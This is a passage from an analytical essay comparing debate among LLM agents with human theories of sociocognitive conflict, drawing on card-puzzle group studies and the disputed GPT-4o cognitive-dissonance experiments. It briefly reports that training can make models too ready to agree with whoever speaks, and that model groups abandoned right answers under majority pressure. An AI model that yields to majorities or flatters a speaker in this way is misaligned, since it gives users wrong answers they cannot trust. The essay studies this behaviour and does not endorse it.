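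It is also doubtful that models are vigilant in the way the theory requires. In the study by Tak and colleagues, 543 groups began with all three agents right, and in 35 per cent of them at least one agent ended up wrong. When only one agent began with the right answer, all three ended up right in about half of the groups, which was more often than in human groups. But model groups followed majorities more closely than people did, settled on an answer earlier, and often never mentioned a card that only one member had picked.

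People have social reasons to defend an answer, because losing an argument can make them look foolish. A model has no reputation to protect from one conversation to the next, so it should concede more easily, but training can make it too ready to agree with whoever speaks. Giving agents a status doesn't reproduce the human pattern either. When Tak and colleagues made one agent a teacher and the others students, the discussions became more rigid, but the teachers did not simply dominate, and some abandoned a right answer they had started with.

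### The dispute over cognitive dissonance

The comparison with human partners would be closer if a model had views of its own to protect. Some psychologists have reported signs of this in GPT-4o while studying cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel after acting against their own views. Unlike cognitive conflict, dissonance is often relieved by changing the view to fit the action, without learning anything about the problem. For example, someone who agrees to write an essay against their own opinion tends to move towards the essay's position. The change is usually stronger when the person feels free to refuse.

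Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader. They asked the model to ignore the essay and give its true view, but its ratings still followed the essay. In a second study with 900 trials, they sometimes ordered the model to write a particular essay and sometimes told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful. Ratings after essays for and against Putin differed by 3.23 standard deviations when the model was under orders and by 4.18 when it had a nominal choice.

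Lehr and colleagues accept that an essay in the model's context window could influence the ratings without any dissonance, but they argue that this would not explain the effect of choice. They describe the result as a functional counterpart of human selfhood and leave open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study, but in some trials the user supplied the essay, so the model had not written anything. The model's ratings still shifted toward the essay's position. A person might also be swayed by reading an essay, but dissonance requires that the person did something inconsistent with their view.

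This weakens the case for dissonance, but it does not explain the effect of choice, because Cummins and colleagues did not vary that part of the prompt. They argue that small changes in wording often have large and arbitrary effects on a model. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated the model as human and report new data that they say refute the criticism.

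The choice effect may have a simpler explanation. People who volunteer to praise a politician usually like that politician, and a model trained on human writing could reproduce this association without having a self to keep consistent. The experiments have not ruled out this explanation, so they give little reason to think that GPT-4o has views to protect.

The same caution applies to debate. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, agents in the minority tended to keep their first answers, right or wrong. An agent's first answer remains in its context, just as the essay does, and its presence alone may influence the next answer, even if the result looks like a person defending a position.

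### The five predictions

The theory of sociocognitive conflict led to five predictions for any group of reasoners. Researchers have tested some of them on language models, though rarely on purpose.

Several experiments have tested whether disagreement helps beyond the information it transfers, and most of them suggest it does not. Discussion seldom beats a vote that uses the same amount of compute, and Hao and colleagues found that reading peers' reasons produced about as many new errors as corrections. Pecher's mixed group did better than models revising alone, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of disagreement from the benefit of learning the others' answers.

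**Two wrong partners can reach the right answer if they are wrong in different ways.** Tak and colleagues provide the closest test, because nobody started with a fully correct answer in 2,771 of their model groups and 320 of their human groups. A member who picks E and 4 in the original puzzle still judges two of the four cards correctly and scores 50 per cent, so a group whose members all start wrong can improve its score without solving the puzzle.

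| Different wrong answers at the start | Gain over the average starting score, models (points) | Same, people (points) | Gain over the best starting score, models (points) | Same, people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.9 | +5.1 | +9.9 | +5.1 |
| 2 | +15.5 | +9.9 | +6.3 | −0.8 |
| 3 | +17.7 | +13.6 | +2.6 | −3.3 |

Groups improved more on average when their members were wrong in different ways, as the theory predicts. But model groups that shared a single wrong answer also gained 9.9 points, with nothing to disagree about. A second look at the puzzle could explain that gain, which leaves 6 to 8 points of the more varied groups' gain for disagreement to explain. Some of those points probably come from members adopting the best answer already in the group, since the gain over the best starting score shrinks as the answers become more varied. The groups also differed in their models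 and puzzles.

Individual cases are even harder to interpret. *MAD-Fact* (2025), which has agents debate whether statements are true, reports a case in which all three agents began by agreeing on a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one, after one agent changed its answer in the second round. Under the theory, such a group should keep its wrong answer, so this case is better evidence that reconsidering helps than that conflict does. The download problem that ChatGPT and Bard solved together fits the theory's prediction better, though ChatGPT might have corrected itself there too.

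The Geneva theory predicts that a weaker partner can help a stronger one, but only if the weaker partner makes sense. The evidence is mixed. In Pecher's sample, Mistral Large did worse with three smaller critics than it did alone, and the thesis suggests that this was because it had no stronger model to learn from. But in the error-finding experiments by Chen, Niu and colleagues, pairs could beat their stronger member when the rules called for evidence. No experiment has compared coherent with incoherent objections from the same weak model. Pecher's sham critics were incoherent in a sense, and no model gained from them, but they included strong models as well as weak ones.

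**How the partners handle the conflict decides the result.** This prediction has the best support. In the same experiments, examining the evidence worked better than trying to win or to agree. This favours the Geneva group's view over the argumentative theory, which predicts that one-sided advocates will do well if their audience judges carefully. But models may be poor judges, in which case the argumentative theory would not predict that debate works. Pecher wrote the critics' instructions to increase adversarial pressure but did not test cooperative instructions.

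**Gains last when the partner is gone.** For models, only experiments with training can test this prediction, and those experiments have not shown that disagreement caused the gains. An agent that keeps its message history could also benefit for a shorter time by applying what it read to a new problem. The students in Smith's genetics course applied what they had learned in this way when they answered a second question alone. None of the debate experiments described here gave agents a second question to answer alone.
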